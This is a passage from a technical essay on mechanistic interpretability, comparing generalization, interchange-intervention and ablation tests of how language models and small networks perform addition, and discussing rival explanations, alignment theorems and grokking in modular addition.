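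A mismatched patch would be most useful if the researchers recorded which wrong answer the model gave. Suppose a model fails on 226 + 68 and receives activations from 130 + 45. If it then answers 175, the patch has carried over the donor's answer. This can't be seen with matched numbers, because the donor's answer is also the correct one. Researchers could also use 200 + 94 as a donor, which has different numbers but the same sum as 226 + 68. If it repaired the failure as well as a matched donor does, the patch would not need to contain the original numbers.

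The repairs still show that the rest of the model can turn the same neurons' activity into the right token in more than one format, which supports a shared final stage. They do not show where the failure starts, because a different circuit earlier in the model would also put the shared neurons into the wrong state. The "wrong state" and "separate circuit" explanations therefore conflict only if they refer to the same part of the model. Naganna and colleagues did not examine the attention heads that bring the numbers to the last token, but they cite earlier work in which the heads that do this for plain sums failed on word problems and code.

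The neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. For addition, 54% of the labelled shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, compared with 5% expected by chance. The average over the four operators was 31%. So the bag of heuristics extends beyond bare sums, at least in the later layers and on problems that the model solves, though many of its neurons respond a little differently in each format.

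### How similar two mechanisms must be

Whether a mechanism counts as the same on different inputs depends partly on how much similarity the investigator requires. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured this similarity in gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ablated the connections between the model's components, more than 79,000 of them, and ranked them by how much each ablation changed performance. He compared the rankings by their correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

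Whether the measurements show one mechanism for all lengths or a different mechanism for each length depends on how high the correlation between two circuits must be for them to count as the same. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations form one family, so some components matter for every length. At 0.6, they form about five families, including one for sums of two equally long numbers and another for sums with a much longer first number. As the threshold approaches 1, every combination becomes its own family.

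The families correspond to differences in the model's accuracy, which declined smoothly within a family and changed sharply between families. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first, and in some cases reversing the order changed accuracy by more than 20%. Sun infers that the model doesn't treat a + b and b + a as the same problem. However, a ranking shows which connections matter but not what they compute. The model may therefore use different algorithms for two families, or the same algorithm with different connections.

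### Predicting which answers will be wrong

If a model can stop using a mechanism on new inputs, checking whether the mechanism is in use might reveal which answers to distrust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They started with mechanisms identified in earlier research and located the relevant variables using only inputs that the model answered correctly.

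Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model finds a city's country, stores it at a certain location and then gives it as the answer. The model answers "Peru" when asked about Lima. The investigator copies the state at that location from this run into several runs about other cities, all of which the model is known to answer correctly without the intervention. If those runs then give "Peru", the answer about Lima probably came through the expected mechanism. The score is the share of runs that switch, and computing it doesn't require knowing Lima's country.

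Another method, *value probing*, takes less compute. It trains a classifier to read the variable from the same location, and the score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value. A low score means the state lies between the familiar values or outside their range.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two standard ones. One uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its own output. The other is a *correctness probe*, trained on right and wrong answers to predict whether the model will answer correctly from its state at the prompt's last token. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for one of the two changes they made to each task. For confidence and counterfactual simulation,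 it shows the better of the tested versions.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| | Another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
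| Give a city's country | Original | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| | Labels in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | Original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| | A distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| | Rephrased instructions | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

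On the original inputs, a correctness probe sometimes did better than counterfactual simulation. On the changed inputs, counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of 10 tests and improved on the earlier methods by almost 14% on average. It also continued to perform well as the inputs became harder. In the task about cities, the basic confidence score reached 0.90 when the prompt included two examples from Vietnam but fell to 0.69 with examples from Suriname, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

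The method cannot detect errors from a mechanism that persists but gives wrong answers. On 457 + 346, the short-carry adder stores "no carry" for the hundreds column and returns 703 instead of 803. If an investigator copies that state into other sums, those sums will also lack the carry, as the stored value predicts, so the mechanism scores highly even though its original answer was wrong. The good results in the table suggest that most errors in these tasks were of another kind, in which the model never properly computed the variable.

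These tests are also weaker evidence of generality than the word "predict" suggests. The method requires running the model several times on each new input, so it flags individual doubtful answers but does not give an error rate in advance. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that don't alter the correct procedure. A new currency sign doesn't make prices harder to compare, whereas longer numbers give an adder more carries to handle.

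IIA on the original inputs and AUC-ROC generally rose together, but the link disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes the variables at those locations whether or not it answers correctly.

The study of bracket strings complicates the idea that only causally important states are good predictors. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for attention heads whose pattern on familiar strings marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers made all heads attend evenly to every position, networks with one type of head followed the rule less, but networks with another type followed it more. The second type predicted that a network would follow the rule but did not help it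 do so, and a quarter of these heads changed what they attended to on unfamiliar strings.

Huang and colleagues rank the answers of a single model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues instead predict which rule a network will follow, using a correlation across many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they could observe. This approach is hard to apply to a large language model, because nobody can train hundreds of copies to find out which internal signs go with which rule.

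### When the explanation fails and the network doesn't

Extrapolation can also go wrong because the investigator's description is incomplete. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that predicted closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. The networks seemed to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, then look back to the last unmatched bracket at the same depth. They were almost perfect on unfamiliar arrangements of brackets but about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

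The researchers simplified the second step by keeping only four dimensions of the states that direct attention. Investigators often make such simplifications so that a network is easier to understand. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but often differed on unfamiliar ones, where the original still gave right answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original's generality.

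Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, had the opposite fault. It matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but was slightly *more* accurate on deeper nesting, where the original spread its attention too widely. A simplification could therefore match the original under one change of distribution but not under another.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example of how this can happen in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest dimensions of its internal states, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify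 the hard one better than chance.

The same problem appeared in networks that complete computer code. Networks trained on Java were harder to simplify accurately on other programming languages, especially where they had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. This gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

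Sometimes the same components work on a new set of inputs, but the algorithm attributed to them does not. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) re-examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given the text "John and Mary visited a shop, and John handed a drink to", the circuit supplies the name "Mary". According to earlier researchers, it finds the names, rules out any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left.

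If the prompt also mentions that Mary was happy, both names occur twice and this algorithm cannot choose between them. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, and the circuit on its own did even better. The table gives the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong names, with higher numbers meaning a stronger preference for the right one. Faithfulness here is the circuit's difference divided by the model's, so 1 is ideal.

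| Times the right name occurs | Whole model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit's success came from the way researchers test circuits. They replace every path outside the circuit with its average, and the original circuit contains a path for only one repeated name, the wrong one. With the other paths gone, the circuit could rule out only the wrong name, so the test had in effect supplied the answer. Judging the mechanism's generality by the isolated circuit's performance would have suggested that the new prompts barely affected it, even though the full model's predictions were becoming less certain.

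Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit that the model uses on the new prompts. It contained all 26 components of the original circuit, with 10 more connections when the right name occurred twice and 20 more when it occurred three times. The mechanism looks the same if we compare only the components, but the algorithm is different because the model must now choose between repeated names, which it does partly based on which one came first.

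### Extrapolating a measured degree of generality

These cases suggest how to break down a prediction about a new distribution. Let q be the share of inputs, weighted by D′, on which the original mechanism still produces the answer. Let a be its accuracy on those inputs, and b the network's accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy under D′ = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

An investigator with a correct description of the mechanism can work out a without running the network. For the short-carry adder on random three-digit numbers, a is 95.5%. But the description can't be used to work out b, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the adder's mechanism handled a random 90% of such sums and something unknown handled the rest, accuracy could be anywhere from 86% to 96%. If q is also unknown, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however high the coverage was under D.

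An investigator therefore has to estimate q on inputs from D′, for example by repeating the interchange interventions there. If 300 independent swaps between such inputs all succeed, the investigator can be 95% confident that at least 99% of swaps under D′ would succeed. Repeating the interventions is far less work than finding the mechanism again, because the hypothesis and the alignment already exist. It also catches a faulty simplification, since the swaps take place in the original network. A few failures would not by themselves show that the network is using another mechanism, because it may be running the same algorithm with a variable stored in a different location.

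Testing a mechanism on new inputs shows only whether it holds up under the kind of change tested. In the Llama models, mostly the same late neurons remained the most important when a sum was reworded, while in gemma-2-2b, lengthening the numbers changed which connections mattered most. Separate figures for generality across new wording, longer numbers and a wider range are therefore more useful for extrapolation than a single average.

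## Why generalization, intervention and ablation tests disagree

Different tests of the same network can seem to contradict each other even when each is done correctly. High accuracy on new inputs may suggest a general algorithm, while intervention or ablation tests may suggest a set of narrow rules. These results often don't conflict, because the tests estimate different quantities.

### What each test estimates

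A generalization test estimates accuracy, which is 1 − err_D(N). It compares the network's output with the target function on one input at a time and averages the results, weighted by D. It involves no hypothesis about how the network computes its outputs, so a complete lookup table passes.

An interchange test estimates how well a network agrees with a proposed algorithm. For each pair of inputs, it compares the network's output after a swap with the output the algorithm would give after the same swap, then averages the results over pairs. The test doesn't check whether either output is correct. If the proposed algorithm is the short-carry adder's own procedure, the adder agrees with it on every swap, even on sums the adder gets wrong.

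Some swaps also create internal states that no ordinary input produces. For example, adding the units digits 7 and 1 never produces a carry out of the units column, but a swap can combine those digits with a carry. Knowing the network's output on every input in the domain may therefore not be enough to work out its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

An ablation test estimates a loss of performance:

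loss = score of the intact network − score with the component fixed at v.

Both scores are averages over individual inputs. The replacement value v might be zero, an average, or the component's value on some other input, and the score might count correct answers or measure a change in logits. An ablation test can be run without proposing an algorithm, and a large loss of performance isn't evidence for any particular one.

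| Test | Averages over | What the investigator chooses besides D |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Single inputs | Target function and δ |
| Interchange | Pairs of inputs | Proposed algorithm, alignment, and what counts as the same output |
| Ablation | Single inputs, with one component altered | Component, replacement value and metric |

### One adder, three tests

The short-carry adder does well on some of these tests and badly on others, although its procedure never changes. On three-digit numbers with random digits, it carries 1 into the hundreds when the tens digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of sums. School addition also carries 1 into the hundreds when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. This happens for another 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of sums, so the correct carry is 1 for 49.5% of sums.

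The adder is wrong only on the extra 4.5%, which gives an accuracy of 95.5%. On twenty-digit numbers its accuracy is 42.0%.

Suppose an investigator uses the interchange test to check whether the adder stores the true carry into the hundreds. Each swap copies the stored carry from a source into a base. The adder always gets the last two digits of a three-digit sum right, so its output matches the prediction whenever the source's stored carry is correct. This is true of 95.5% of random sources, whatever the base. If the investigator uses only sources whose tens digits add up to 9, the adder always stores 0, and agreement drops to 55%, the share of these sources whose true carry is 0.

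With random sources, a location with no influence on the output would score 0.45 × 0.495 + 0.55 × 0.505, or about 50%, so the tested location's 95.5% is good evidence that it holds something close to the true carry. With the selected sources, a location with no influence would score 50.5%, and the tested location's 55% is hardly better.

The ablation sets the hundreds carry to 0. The short-carry adder is then right only when the true carry is 0, and its accuracy falls from 95.5% to 50.5%. School addition also falls to 50.5%, because the two programs are identical on three-digit numbers once this carry is fixed. They differ only in how much accuracy they lose, which is 45 points for the short-carry adder and 49.5 for school addition.

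| Test | Inputs | Short-carry adder | School addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Three digits | 95.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Twenty digits | 42.0% | 100% |
| Agreement with the true carry | Three digits, random sources | 95.5% | 100% |
| Agreement with the true carry | Three digits, sources whose tens digits add up to 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the hundreds carry set to 0 | Three digits | 50.5% | 50.5% |

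Investigators who each looked at only one row of this table could conclude that the adder is nearly general, that it fails on most long sums, that it computes the true carry, or that it doesn't. All the numbers are correct and describe the same short program.

### Different inputs, tolerances and metrics

Some disagreements disappear once each result includes its settings. An accuracy of 95.5% on three-digit numbers is compatible with 42.0% on twenty-digit numbers, because each result uses a different D in err_D. The effect of an ablation also depends on the inputs. If all prices end in 00, the hundreds carry is always 0 and removing it changes no answers, but if they all end in 99, the carry is always 1 and removing it makes every answer wrong.

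Several apparent conflicts between the addition studies are of this kind. For example, GPT-J was much less accurate in one study than in another, but the second study used smaller numbers and a different prompt.

Tolerances and metrics can have effects just as large. When the short-carry adder makes an error on three-digit numbers, its answer is off by exactly 100. If the tolerance δ is set to 100, its accuracy is 100%, every swap of the hundreds carry agrees with the true carry, and the ablation causes no loss. An investigator using that tolerance would conclude that the carry doesn't matter.

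The result of an intervention test also depends on how much of the output has to match. If an investigator swaps the carry into the leftmost column of twenty-digit sums, the adder agrees with school addition on 95% of swaps when only the digits written for that column are compared. Agreement falls to about 42% when the whole answer is compared, because the base run usually contains carry errors in other columns.

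The figures from the addition studies therefore aren't on the same scale, and none of them is a share of correct answers. The faithfulness of 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report is based on a ratio of logits, while the 86% for GPT-J's helix is based on a change in logits. The 91% is the share of neurons that match a rule, using a lenient threshold for a match.

Treating generality as a matter of degree resolves these disagreements only by allowing all the statements to be true of the same network. It doesn't provide a way to convert one test's score into another or to choose the tests' settings.

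### Different levels of description

The main dispute about addition is harder to settle because one side describes individual neurons and the other describes the shape of a whole layer's activity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that philosophers of science accept several explanations of one thing when these work at different levels of abstraction. But descriptions at different levels can still contradict each other. Showing that they fit together requires explaining how the parts at one level make up the parts at the other.

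Part of such an account is easy to sketch for the rules and the helix. Suppose a neuron's activity follows cos(2π(n − 2)/5), where n is the sum. This value is 1 when n divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, about 0.31 when the remainder is 1 or 3, and about −0.81 when it is 0 or 4. If the neuron responds only when the value is above 0.5, an investigator who plots its activity will see the rule "the sum leaves a remainder of 2". Five such neurons, one for each remainder, together give the sum's position on the dial with a period of 5, so the dial would correctly describe the group even though the rule correctly describes a single neuron.

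This shows that the two accounts could both be true, but not that they are. A full account would state which neurons belong to which dial and predict which answers should get worse when an investigator removes some of them. The best evidence for a link comes from GPT-J, where the important neurons kept about three quarters of their performance when formulas based on the helix replaced their input. The helix explained less in Llama3.1-8B, so the link is weaker for the model family that Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied.

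Adding D, δ and ε to "neurons follow rules" and "the layer adds angles" doesn't connect the two claims, even if both cover the same inputs with the same tolerance.

### Rival claims about one variable

Investigators can also disagree about the same variable when they use the same inputs and tolerance. One might propose that the adder's hundreds location holds the true carry, and another that it holds the short carry. On random swaps, the true-carry hypothesis scores 95.5% and the short-carry hypothesis scores 100%, so both pass when ε is 5%.

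The two hypotheses still conflict, because the short carry and the true carry have different values for 4.5% of sources and the location can't hold both. On those sources, every swap agrees with the short carry, not the true carry. A generous tolerance hides this conflict. To resolve it, an investigator should test the inputs on which the hypotheses differ.

Baeumel and colleagues' explanation of models' carry errors contains a conflict of this sort. Their formal rule has a model guess at random when the next column adds up to 9. But in their opening example, 147 + 255, they describe the models as expecting no carry, which is what the short-carry adder does. On random sums, the two versions get the first digit right almost equally often, 95% of the time for guessing and 95.5% for assuming no carry. They differ when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce no carry, because guessing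 is then right half the time and assuming no carry is always right. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between these two predictions, so neither version fits, and no choice of D or ε would make both versions true on those sums.

Evidence can sometimes decide between rivals, as when the pattern of GPT-J's errors counted against the idea that it drops carries.

### Several perfect explanations of one small network

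Rival explanations are a more serious problem when they all score perfectly on every test. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost completely. In their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR without error after they removed every neuron and connection outside the circuit, which is an extreme form of ablation. They found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates such as AND and OR, and accepted any labelling consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable labellings on average.

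They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

- Find out whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and return 1 if both are true.
- Find out whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and return 1 if either is true.

Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 100%, and Méloux and colleagues counted 159 such alignments in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

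Grading can't remove this disagreement because the alignments all score 100% on the same four inputs, with the same metric and no errors allowed. Changing the weights on the inputs can't separate them either, since an alignment with no failed swaps scores 100% under any weighting D.

#### How different the explanations are

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and method of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, some incompatible explanations are very similar. For another XOR network, they searched 56 formulas and found that four had perfect alignments. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in giving each neuron the opposite label, such as "not both inputs are 1" instead of "both inputs are 1". The other two contain a step that never changes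 the result.

The tests are also small, since four inputs allow only 16 ordered swaps per variable. For the variable "at least one input is 1" in the simplest algorithm, only 5 of the 16 should change the output. A perfect score is therefore easier to reach than for the sum of two three-digit numbers.

Swapping two variables together can eliminate some rival explanations. Consider a hypothetical network with three hidden neurons, P, Q and R. P and Q each hold A + B, while R holds 0, 1 or 4 when A + B is 0, 1 or 2. The network returns 1 if P + Q − R is positive. P + Q − R equals 0, 1 and 0 in these three cases, so the network computes A XOR B.

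Suppose P holds "at least one input is 1" and R holds "not both". All 16 swaps of P and all 16 swaps of R give the predicted output. This is also true if Q replaces P in the alignment, so the same algorithm has two perfect alignments.

If we copy P and R together from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the algorithm predicts an output of 1, because both of its variables now have the source's values. But Q still holds 0, so the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the network returns 0. Five of the 16 joint swaps fail, and five also fail when the alignment uses Q in place of P. If the alignment instead assigns "at least one input is 1" to P and Q together, all single and joint swaps succeed.

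The simplest algorithm in the search of 56 formulas has two alignments that agree on the neuron for "not both" but put "at least one" in different neurons of the same three-neuron layer. If both alignments pass every test that swaps one variable, each must fail a test that swaps both. This is because swapping both variables under one alignment can create the same state as swapping one variable under the other, while the two alignments predict opposite outputs for that state. Some of the competing explanations therefore survive because variables are tested one at a time, as they also are in most studies of larger networks. Joint swaps might still leave more than one explanation.

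#### Whether it matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to help someone predict or control a network, in which case several may work equally well. They compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. They doubt that we can use simplicity to choose between explanations, and ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

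How competing explanations differ determines whether a network's position on a scale of generality is in doubt. The two XOR algorithms both cover the whole domain, so the network's position would be the same with either, even though the tests don't show which one it runs. The position would be in doubt if a general algorithm and a lookup table both fitted the same network perfectly.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

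A theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, implies exactly this for alignments of unlimited complexity. It states that any algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
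3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues defend these assumptions as reasonable, though not universal. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption that different inputs produce different internal states, if we ignore arithmetic rounding.

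In the proof, the alignment first rewrites the internal states in new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. This is possible because different inputs produce different internal states. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate, because the input determines the variable's value.

The other step deals with swaps, which combine coordinates from different inputs. No ordinary input produces these combinations, so the alignment can map each one to any unused internal state. The proof uses a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough such states, because a layer has uncountably many and the swaps need only countably many.

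A network might look up three-digit sums in a table while an investigator claims that it adds by columns. Column addition predicts that swapping the carry from the units column will give 808. The network has no carry to swap, but the alignment can map the combined coordinates to a state from which the network outputs 808. The alignment does this for every swap, so the IIA is 100% even though the alignment performs the column addition and the network only outputs the results.

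#### Alignments learned in practice

A proof that an alignment exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignments of increasing complexity. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear alignments, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, IIA dropped in the network's third layer. Complex alignments eliminated this drop, but they also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

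Another experiment used the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary visited a shop, and John handed a drink to". The algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task, yet complex alignments also matched the algorithm to them. In the largest, the most complex alignment had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Untrained models of every size also reached 100% IIA.

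These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But when Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. An alignment that had captured how a model processes names in general should have worked on both sets.

#### Restricting the alignment

The usual reply is to limit the alignments, most often to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear alignments rose during training along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear alignments. They also found cases in which a linear alignment's IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear alignment may partly learn the task itself.

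A linear limit can also be too strict. Networks may store information in forms that a rotation can't isolate, and a correct algorithm then gets a low score. For example, the network that stored a partial sum with its sign reversed on some inputs scored 58% for an algorithm that it followed on every input.

Other restrictions come from tests applied to the network itself. Investigators can require an alignment to work on inputs outside its training set, which the alignments for names failed to do. They can also count the alignment's length as part of the explanation's length. The alignment in the proof is in effect a table with an entry for every swap, so as the domain grows, it grows at least as fast as a table of sums. If its length counts, "this network adds by columns" is no longer a short description of a lookup table.

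So a graded claim about a network's internal process must also specify the class of permitted alignments. Widening the class can raise the best possible IIA but never lower it, and by the theorem, IIA can reach 100% for every algorithm if the class is unrestricted. Choosing a class is harder than choosing D, because a network's users can say which inputs they expect but not how the network stores its variables. Restricting the class doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues still found several perfect alignments when they aligned variables only with individual neurons or groups of neurons, which is far stricter than allowing any rotation.

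### States outside the network's normal range

The theorem relies on states that the network never reaches by itself, and ordinary interventions often create such states too. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the normal states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates in every possible way eventually produces a state outside the normal range, unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

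In tests on trained networks, three common methods each produced sets of states that differed measurably from the normal ones. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and making interchange interventions with a learned alignment.

This can make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a small network in which three units take a four-number state as input. Each unit outputs 0 if its total is negative, and the network classifies the state as A if the three outputs sum to more than 0. To turn class B states into class A, an investigator adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

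| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention seems to work, since both class B states now give the answer "class A". But the state (0, 0, 1, 0) changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive for every normal state. The change in this state is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

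An intervention can also have side effects that tests miss. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, class C, and a number that represents the context. After the same intervention on (0, 0, 1, 0), the network switches to class C when the context exceeds 0.75. Without an intervention, it can do so only above 1.25. Tests limited to context values of 0.75 or below would not reveal this difference.

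An unusual state can be harmless if later steps ignore the unusual part, for example when they use only a number's sign and the swap changes only its size. Whether a state is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A state that is harmless to a claim about a whole layer may mislead someone studying one unit inside it. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

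Ablation has the same difficulty. Setting the short-carry adder's hundreds carry to its average would store 0.45, a carry that no sum produces. If the next step rounds down, the result is the same as with a carry of zero. A trained network might respond to such a value differently, and the measured loss would then partly reflect that response.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment with an added penalty on the distance between a swapped state and the average of normal states in which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In a language model with about 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. On artificial data, alignments trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller deviations make hidden routes less likely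 but do not rule them out. Keeping swapped states close to normal ones probably wouldn't block the construction in the theorem either, since an unlimited alignment could pick unused states very close to normal ones.

A failure found by intervention can sometimes be checked on ordinary inputs. For example, copying a carry from the units into the short-carry adder's run on 457 + 341 gave 708, whereas school addition with the same copied carry gives 808. The units digits 7 and 1 never produce a carry, so one could object that the failure comes from an impossible state. But 459 + 349 has the same tens and hundreds digits, and its units add up to 18, which leaves the same written digit, 8, and a real carry of 1. The adder again returns 708 instead of 808.

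## Whether a sharp boundary remains between algorithm and heuristics

The short-carry adder and school addition have different error rates, but that does not settle whether the two programs also differ in kind. Someone who believes in a boundary between algorithms and heuristics would say that they do, and that the different error rates are only a result of this.

During training, some networks seem to jump between heuristics and a general algorithm, which is some evidence that a sharp boundary remains. If the two were ends of a continuum, one might expect the change to be gradual.

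### Grokking in modular addition

*Modular addition* keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs of numbers. The network soon got these pairs right but did badly on the others for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs then rose sharply to almost 100%.

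The finished network adds by rotating numbers around circles, much like the Clock procedure that later research proposed for language models. It uses five circles, each with its own frequency k, which sets how far around the circle each number is from the next. The score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

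All five waves peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then used these five frequencies to study earlier stages of training. They measured the *loss*, the error that training reduces, in two altered versions of the network. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only these frequencies in the network's output scores. For the *excluded loss*, they removed them and tested the network on its training data.

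| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on the circles, even for pairs it had already memorized. During those 8,000 epochs, its results on unseen pairs did not reflect the change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, because using the circles takes smaller weights than storing memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks did not grok.

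A gradual change inside a network can produce a jump in accuracy because the network outputs whichever answer has the highest score. Suppose that, on unseen pairs, leftover memorized material adds 5 points to a wrong answer's score, while the circles' contribution to the correct answer's score grows slowly from 0 to 10. The output becomes correct only when the circles' contribution passes 5. This can't be the full explanation, since the loss on unseen pairs also fell quickly, and loss depends on the scores themselves. But the cleanup phase took 4,600 epochs, more than half as long as circuit formation.

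*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at epoch 5,000, because nobody yet knew the five frequencies. The measures therefore track progress towards one known endpoint, and could miss another procedure that the network used only temporarily. The parts of the mechanism may also form at different times. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the last layer of such networks typically becomes organized before the representations of the input numbers settle.

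Grokking is compatible with a sharp boundary between algorithms and heuristics. The mixture of memorized answers and rotation in this network may have changed gradually while the two mechanisms remained distinct. Grokking therefore supports the view that whole networks lie on a continuum, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms inside them do.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

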